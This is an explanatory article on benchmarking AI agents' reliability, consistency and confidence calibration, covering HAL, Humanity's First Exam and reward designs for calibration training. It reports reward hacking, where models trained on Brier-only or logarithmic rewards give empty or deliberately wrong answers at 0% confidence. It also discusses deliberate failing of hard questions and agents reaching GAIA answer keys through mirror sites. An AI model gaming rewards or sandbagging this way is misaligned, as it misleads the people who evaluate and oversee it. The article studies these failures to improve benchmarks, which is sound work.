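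The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and may issue a refund or cancel a flight. Because 24 of its 50 airline tasks contain errors, Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

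They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources.
- **Predictability** covers calibration, separation and the Brier score.
- **Robustness** compares normal accuracy with accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions have different wording.
- **Safety** covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm this does.

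Each agent rated its own work after finishing a task, and this rating served as its stated confidence in that run. The calibration score is 1 minus the ECE, and the Brier score is also reported as 1 minus its usual value, so higher is better for both. Separation is measured by AUROC, but the printed formula gives no credit for ties, while the standard AUROC gives half. If the code follows the printed formula, agents that often repeat the same round number get too low a separation score.

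Outcome consistency uses the share of runs $\hat{p}_t$ in which the agent completes task $t$. Over $T$ tasks it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. Five failures therefore score as well as five successes. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that model completed 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, mostly because it failed the same tasks repeatedly. Consistent failure is useful for debugging, but a customer who wants a refund needs the agent to be right as well as consistent.

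### Better calibration or just higher accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues find that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Separation has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. They suggest that developers may be training for calibration deliberately, but can't confirm this because the training methods are secret.

Rising accuracy could explain much of the improvement, because it lowers an overconfident agent's ECE even if its confidence stays the same. Across the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy has a correlation of 0.91 with the calibration score and 0.53 with AUROC.

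The table shows three of the agents, with figures averaged over both benchmarks. The fourth column is accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest average confidence the agent could have stated. The last column shows the Brier-based score the agent would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Agent | Accuracy | Calibration score | Highest possible average confidence | AUROC | 1 − Brier | 1 − Brier if it always stated its accuracy |
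|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.93 | 82% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Highest accuracy | 80.0% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Lowest accuracy | 16.7% | 0.36 | 81% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

If these agents were overconfident throughout, the agent with the highest reliability score was about as confident as the least accurate agent. The first agent's calibration score is much better mainly because it completed 58 percentage points more of the tasks. The most accurate agent seems to have reported near-100% confidence after almost every run, since it got 0.81 in the Brier column and would have got 0.80 by always stating 100%.

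At least 12 of the 15 agents scored worse than they would have by always stating their average accuracy as their confidence. GPT-5.5 is a possible exception. Princeton University's *Agent* page for it lists accuracies of 62.8% and 79.5% on the two benchmarks, with Brier-based scores of 0.80 and 0.84. Always stating those accuracies would have earned 0.77 and 0.84, so its confidence was informative on the first benchmark and scored about the same as a constant guess on the second.

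Accuracy does not fully explain calibration. The agent in the top row is better calibrated than the most accurate agent, and Rabanser and colleagues single out Claude models for good calibration on both benchmarks. But the calibration trend alone is weak evidence that agents have learned to judge their work.

The separation results have a different weakness, which is the small number of τ-bench tasks. An agent that completes 80% of the 26 tasks fails about five, so its AUROC depends heavily on those five. Running each task five times gives 130 outcomes but no new tasks. If the five runs mostly agree, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1, large enough to hide a real improvement or create the appearance of one. GAIA has more than six times as many tasks, so the lack of progress found there is better supported.

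The tracker's notes describe three ways agents could reach GAIA's official answers, including websites that host copies. The Princeton team closed these routes before the final results. On τ-bench, leaving out the 24 faulty tasks improved calibration more than any other measure, which fits the effect of wrong answer keys on Humanity's Last Exam.

HAL's overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out accuracy and safety. The least accurate agent still scores 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the leader. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide rare but serious harm. Leaving out accuracy lets them compare how agents fail, but the score is useful to a customer only when it appears next to accuracy.

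### Sixteen right answers in a row

HAL tests long tasks that agents often fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests how reliably models do easy tasks. Its 544 prompts ask models, for example, to count the mugs in a picture, follow an arrow or reverse a string of letters.

The prompts come in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants that test the same skill with different names, order or layout. The variants can have different answers, so they are closely related questions rather than rewordings of one question. Each model answers every prompt six times without tools.

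If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. The strict score, family pass^4, multiplies the results for the four prompts:

$$\text{family pass}^4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \text{pass}^4_j$$

The score for a family of four prompts estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each prompt four times. A single error in the family's 24 recorded runs lowers the score from 1 to 1/3, although single-run accuracy is still 96%. If the model never solves one of the prompts, the score is 0.

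The top five models get 96% to 98% of single attempts right but average 85.8% on the strict score. The fourth column below shows what the third would be if every error were independent.

| Model | Single run | Four of four on one prompt | Four of four if errors were independent | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 89.6% | 86.9% |
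| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 87.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

For all five, the results are much closer to the case where the same prompts always fail. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, failed about 11 prompts nearly every time and made very few other errors, so a second or third attempt would rarely help.

The family scores show that these errors are spread over many families. A model with 97% single-run accuracy would get all 16 answers right in 61% of families if its errors were independent, and in 97% if the errors were confined to families where it got every answer wrong. If the same prompts failed on every run but were spread randomly across families, the model would get all 16 right in 88.5% of families, which is close to the actual average. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that failing one prompt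 only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. Among the top 12 models, only one prompt failed in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure.

More reasoning mainly made GPT-6.2 Astra more consistent on prompts it could already solve sometimes. At low effort, it got 94.9% of single attempts right and solved 90.7% of the prompts on all four attempts. At the highest effort tested, these figures rose to 97.8% and 97.5%. The chance of at least one success in four attempts was 97.9% at both settings, so extra reasoning did little for prompts the model always failed.

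### What the strict score exaggerates

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability. They base this on another measure, family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right. It reaches 100% if the model solves any one of the four prompts in at least three of its six runs. A model that always solved three prompts in every family and never solved the fourth would score 100% on this measure and 0% on the strict one. Kelly and colleagues would report a reliability gap of 100 points, although the model's results never changed from run to run. They also found that, averaged over 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from prompts that a model never solved in six attempts, and those failures look more like missing ability than bad luck.

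The strict score also magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the strict score. The gap grows more than fourfold, but the margins of error roughly triple, so the strict score separates the two models only somewhat better than single-attempt accuracy does. It is still useful when single-attempt accuracy is near its maximum.

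Faulty answer keys also have a larger effect. If 1% of the prompts had a wrong key, a perfect model could lose about 4% of the families, which is half of GPT-6.2 Astra's total shortfall. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts together caused only 11 failures. Kelly and colleagues checked that prompt and found its answer unambiguous. But a wrong key would produce the same pattern, so repeated runs on several models are an easy way to find prompts that need another check.

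Abstaining counts as failing. Refusals triggered by safety filters affected only 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs, but they lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. A model that said "I don't know" once in 16 attempts would lose as much as one that gave a confident wrong answer once. Repeating a task therefore doesn't correct the reward for guessing, unless the benchmark also reports how often all 16 runs are free of wrong answers.

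The prompts are meant to be easy, but people still get some wrong. Four people attempted each original prompt, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least three had solved. Individual accuracy on these was 90.8%, below the top models' single-run accuracy. Nobody attempted the same prompt more than once, but if errors were independent at that rate, a person would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time. The strict score therefore isn't evidence that people are more reliable.

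The benchmark also includes only prompts that had caused at least one error in a panel of existing models, so its error rates describe known weak spots rather than everyday use. This repeats the selection problem of Humanity's Last Exam, though 16 of the 18 models in the main results were released after the prompts were complete.

Humanity's First Exam used a second model to label whether wrong answers contained doubts or alternatives, but it did not record the tested models' confidence. The second model found such hedges in 39% of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The higher rate would help Anthropic's users only if its models hedged less often when they were right. Kelly and colleagues did not label the right answers, so these results don't show whether hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

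### This answer or a fresh run

A model's confidence can refer to the answer it has just given or to the chance that a fresh run would solve the same question. These two values can differ and both be correct. Suppose a model solves an equation in 60% of its runs, and in one run it confirms its solution by substituting it into the equation. A confidence of 95% in that answer can be reasonable, even though a fresh run still has a 60% chance of success.

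A benchmark for people who read a single answer should have the model estimate how likely that answer is to be correct, because the average quality of other answers it might have given doesn't help them. HAL measures this kind of confidence by prompting agents about their finished work.

The chance of success on a fresh run matters when someone has to decide before the work is done. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds needs a warning of low confidence before the agent sends the money. A company also needs the estimate in advance when choosing which tasks to automate or whether to pay for another attempt. For these decisions, the benchmark should collect the model's confidence in a separate call, before the model has seen any solution, and then score it on new runs.

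For a confidence $c$ and $K$ fresh runs with outcomes $y_k$ and success rate $\hat{p}$, the average Brier score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(c-y_k)^2 = (c-\hat{p})^2 + \hat{p}(1-\hat{p}).$$

Only $(c-\hat{p})^2$ depends on the stated confidence. In the example at the start of this section, if the same three questions always fail, a model that states 97% for every question has an average squared gap of 0.029. If its errors are scattered, this average approaches 0 as the number of runs grows. Repeated runs therefore distinguish two cases that look identical on a single run.

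With few runs, $\hat{p}$ is imprecise, so even a model that states exactly the right chance $p$ has an expected gap of $p(1-p)/K$. For a 50% chance and five runs, this is 0.05. Subtracting $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(K-1)$ from each question's gap removes this bias on average.

A user who needs several successes in a row can't reliably calculate the chance of that by raising either kind of confidence to a power. If a model always answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other three, its chance of four successes in a row is 100% on each of the 97 and zero on each of the three, but 0.97⁴ gives about 89% for every question.

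Fact-checkers have found similar variation in chatbots' answers to questions of public interest. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact reports putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff manually assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, but a few chatbots were clearly inconsistent.

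Full Fact scores consistency separately from factual accuracy and timeliness. This is sensible because a chatbot can consistently repeat an outdated rule, and its answer should change when the law does. But when questions are asked daily, answers can differ because of random variation or because the facts, the sources or the chatbot itself have changed. Asking each question several times on the same day would help separate these causes. Full Fact also checks whether chatbots communicate uncertainty, but it does not use numerical confidence levels that could be compared with their success rates.

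A benchmark also has to define a fresh run. Rabanser and colleagues reduced random variation in the models' word choices as far as the settings allowed, and they warn that this may overstate reliability under other settings. Kelly and colleagues used each provider's default settings. The request for a confidence estimate should specify the new run's reasoning effort and tools, and whether the question will be worded the same way, since many of the agents in HAL were sensitive to rephrased instructions.

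## Models trained to report their own accuracy

Developers can train a model directly for calibration. Rabanser and colleagues suspected that this had happened with recent agents but could not confirm it. Such training can help users, but it makes a calibration score harder to interpret. A model that states 70% confidence on a medical question may have noticed a weak step in its answer, or it may have learned in training that it gets about 70% of medical questions right. That learned rate would not help it judge its answers in a subject it wasn't trained on.

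### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

The usual training of a reasoning model rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, whatever its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on a version of HotpotQA, and the model ended up stating close to 100% on almost every answer. They trained another copy with a reward that subtracts the squared confidence error from the mark for correctness:

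$$\text{reward} = y - (c-y)^2$$

Averaged over a test, this is accuracy minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - \left[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

When the model honestly states $c = p$, the subtracted term is zero and the average score is $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so a model choosing between two answers does best by giving the one more likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 20% chance earns 0.04.

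Training on the Brier score alone can reward a model for giving wrong answers. A model that reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, has a penalty of 0, the best possible score. Damani and colleagues took a model with 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which reduced its accuracy to zero but made its Brier score and ECE perfect.

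The reward for correctness also has to be large enough that a model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards meet this condition in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the squared error counts $k$ times as much as correctness, the reward is safe only for $k$ up to 1. At $k = 2$, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt on every question where the model has less than a 50% chance of being right.

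The logarithmic score is unsafe at any weight because its penalties have no upper limit. If a correct answer earns one point, a model scores higher on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. When Damani and colleagues tested this reward on a toy task of predicting random draws, the model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. On HotpotQA the same reward did little harm, and accuracy was still 59.5%, so a developer could use an unsafe reward without noticing. Tan and colleagues found models gaming unsafe rewards on realistic datasets, but only on some questions.

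### Penalties for errors, with abstention

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with the stated penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct mathematics problems, each with a random correctness threshold $t$ and the matching penalty in the prompt. In early tests, the model did not learn to use the threshold. Its refusals hardly changed with $t$, and it declined some problems even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

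Wu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt and asked for a confidence $c$ instead. For each possible threshold, they count the answer as given if $c$ is at least $t$ and as an abstention otherwise. On a rescaled version of the marks, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$. Averaging over all thresholds equally gives

$$\int_0^c (2y-1)\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2cy - c^2.$$

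Because $y$ is always 0 or 1, this equals $y - (c-y)^2$, the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight than others never lets a model gain reward by making a deliberate error.

A model learns much less about its own accuracy when it is trained with a single fixed threshold. Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned 0.5 for abstaining, so it only had to learn whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. When they later asked it for confidences, its expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the model trained on the combined reward.

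### Results on unseen datasets

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets, including competition problems (MATH-500) and multiple-choice questions about everyday situations (CommonsenseQA). The last column is the base-rate score $a(1-a)$ for the model trained on the combined reward.

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, combined reward | Accuracy, combined reward | Brier score, combined reward | Base-rate score |
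|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 62% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA | 0.38 | 0.06 | 61% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPQA | 0.60 | 0.16 | 42% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 45% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 0.20 | 0.20 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.09 | 0.30 | 91% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | 0.88 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.24 | 0.11 |

On average over the six unseen datasets, the combined reward cut ECE from 0.46 with ordinary training to 0.21 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68, with slightly higher accuracy. But the model beat its base rate only on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was closest to its accuracy on HotpotQA.

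The average also doesn't show that the model erred in opposite directions on different datasets. It was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA but must have been mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where its 91% accuracy left little room for overconfidence. Its confidence seems to have changed too little between easy and hard datasets, as if it were still tied to its success rate in training. The ordinary model looks better on CommonsenseQA only because, as Damani and colleagues point out, it states 85% to 100% confidence everywhere and the questions happened to be easy.

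Wu and colleagues trained a small model only on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, training raised its AUROC from 0.715 to 0.902. GPT-5 was far more accurate (68% against 39.5%) but had an AUROC of only 0.706. On SimpleQA, training raised the small model's AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704, and they conclude that calibration is a "meta-skill" that transfers to new subjects.

Their figures support this for separation but much less for calibration. The model answered 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.459 on a smoothed version of ECE, which implies an average confidence of roughly 50%. Its Brier score was 0.341, and always stating 5.8% confidence would have given a better score of 0.055. The training algorithm's internal estimate of success had the lowest calibration error of any system on BeyondAIME, at 0.061, but the second highest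 of the nine compared on SimpleQA, at 0.665.

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes models trained to predict whether they knew an answer. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

### Tracking accuracy or consistency

To study what such training teaches, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical exam collection MedMCQA and a program that generates arithmetic problems. They made up five datasets, counting four- and ten-option versions separately.

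The models answered without a chain of thought, so their accuracy on a question was the probability they gave to the right option. An adapted copy of each model, with a small readout attached to its last layer, learned to predict that probability. The copy could no longer answer questions, so it was in effect a trained estimator.

Yax and colleagues tested the models on whole subjects kept out of training: computer science, history and philosophy in MMLU-Pro, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin in MedMCQA. In arithmetic they held out only easy multiplication, which is close to the easy additions and harder multiplications in the training set. On the held-out subjects, the correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the trained predictions.

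A high correlation with accuracy doesn't reveal what the estimator relies on, because a model that concentrates its probability on one option is usually right. Yax and colleagues therefore also measured output consistency:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is largest when they are spread evenly. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right, but its accuracy is 97% in one case and 1% in the other. The test compares two correlations:

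$$\Delta r = r(\text{confidence, accuracy}) - r(\text{confidence, consistency})$$

A positive value means that confidence follows accuracy more closely, and a negative one that it follows consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average Δr |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic, same dataset | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | Held-out subjects, same dataset | −0.12 |
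| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Confidence tracked accuracy only when the test questions closely resembled the training questions. On held-out medical subjects, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. During training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the estimators first learned to track consistency, which carried over to other subjects, and later learned the accuracy of individual training questions, which did not.

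A correlation of 0.81 on unseen medical subjects would still be useful. Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy when nothing better is available, but it fails when a model repeats the same mistake. The role of distance from the training data is also less certain than the table suggests. The farther a question was from the training data, the more the estimators tended to follow consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. That correlation fell to 0.07 when Yax and colleagues attached the readout to the middle of the network, because the estimators then followed accuracy barely more closely than consistency, even in arithmetic.

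The absence of a chain of thought matters more for reasoning models because they can use one to check a calculation and catch a mistake they would otherwise repeat. The study is a reason to test reasoning models for the same weakness, but it doesn't show that they have it.

A model that predicts its own accuracy well may have no special access to it. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict both their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that, on full test sets in mathematics, estimators that read a model's own internal activity predicted its correctness no better than estimators that read another model's. Full test sets can hide a model's advantage in predicting itself, since models that fail the same questions can predict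 each other's errors. But a benchmark used to support claims of self-knowledge should at least check that a model predicts its own correctness better than a second model does.

### Whether the wording matches the model's confidence

Users also judge confidence from wording, such as "clearly" or "I think". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured whether the wording of reasoning traces matches the model's internal confidence, which they call faithful calibration. A language model rates how decisive each step sounds, from 0 to 1. With $D$ for that rating and $C$ for an estimate of internal confidence, the faithfulness of a step is

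$$1 - \lvert D - C \rvert.$$

The formula for faithfulness doesn't include the right answer, so a model can be faithful without being calibrated, or the reverse. A model that is internally almost certain of a wrong answer and writes "clearly" is faithful, although its confidence is misplaced. A model trained to say 60% because it gets 60% of such questions right is calibrated, but it is unfaithful if its internal confidence is close to 100%.

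Gani and colleagues found that faithfulness barely depended on accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 answered 63% of AIME questions correctly and 6% of those in Humanity's Last Exam. Its faithfulness score was 0.79 on both benchmarks when the researchers estimated its internal confidence from token probabilities.

Training on reasoning traces can make a model sound less certain without lowering its internal confidence. After such training, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording on SuperGPQA fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, estimated partly from its hidden activity, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Prompts that asked for honest expressions of doubt barely changed the reasoning models' faithfulness.

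These faithfulness scores are too unsettled for ranking models, because nobody can observe a model's internal confidence directly. Across whole traces, decisive wording had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated by resampling each step. Gani and colleagues also had to scale the token measure to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by 8 and capping the result at 1, and a different divisor would have changed the faithfulness scores.

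A benchmark can more easily check whether the wording of the final answer fits the confidence stated next to it. The wording and the stated confidence may have different causes. When Damani and colleagues told their trained model to skip its written analysis of doubts, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding such an analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the training reward had improved the stated confidence far more than the written analysis did.

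### Safeguards and what they cost

Hidden questions prevent a model from learning its success rate on the exact items in the test. But outsiders can't check the hidden answer keys, and outside audits helped expose the faults in Humanity's Last Exam. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so they need to be replaced regularly. Secrecy doesn't help much if the hidden questions closely resemble public ones. The multiplication problems in the experiment by Yax and colleagues were new to the estimators, which still predicted accuracy on them from similar problems.

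Benchmark organizers can address that weakness by holding out whole domains. They would publish questions in some domains, keep others secret, and compare each model with its base rate in both. A margin of error of about 4 points on accuracy takes 500 questions per domain, so ten domains need 5,000 questions that experts have checked. Naming a secret domain in the published results would encourage developers to train on it. Replacing two domains a year would require 1,000 new questions and make scores harder to compare over time. The organizers also can't be sure that a domain is new to a model, because developers rarely disclose their training data.

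Reporting accuracy beside every confidence score takes almost no extra work, though it makes the leaderboard less tidy. One of the mathematics-trained models that Damani and colleagues tested had the lowest average ECE on unseen datasets, 0.18, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

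Accuracy alone may not expose a model that deliberately fails only hard questions. If the model has a 20% chance of getting each of 300 hard questions right in a set of 1,000, deliberately missing all 300 lowers its accuracy by just 6 points. The benchmark can look for this by also running the same questions without asking for a confidence, which doubles the number of runs.

A benchmark can test whether a model's confidence reflects more than consistency by including errors that the model confidently repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions of SciQ, a measure of disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers varied and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. An estimator that used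 the model's internal activity and was trained on another dataset fell from 0.91 to 0.73, so this activity still held some information about whether an answer was wrong.

The benchmark should include both right and wrong answers that the same model repeats every time, and report the AUROC of the model's stated confidence. Agreement is 100% for every answer in this set, so using it to tell right answers from wrong ones would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A model whose stated confidence scores clearly higher has some information besides agreement about which answers are wrong.

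This safeguard takes the most work, because each model needs its own set of questions. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Suppose a model gets 800 of 4,000 questions wrong and repeats 200 of those errors every time. Running every question 16 times would take 64,000 runs. Running every question once, then repeating only the 800 it got wrong and 300 it got right, would take about 20,000. Experts would then have to check the answer keys for the 200 repeated errors.
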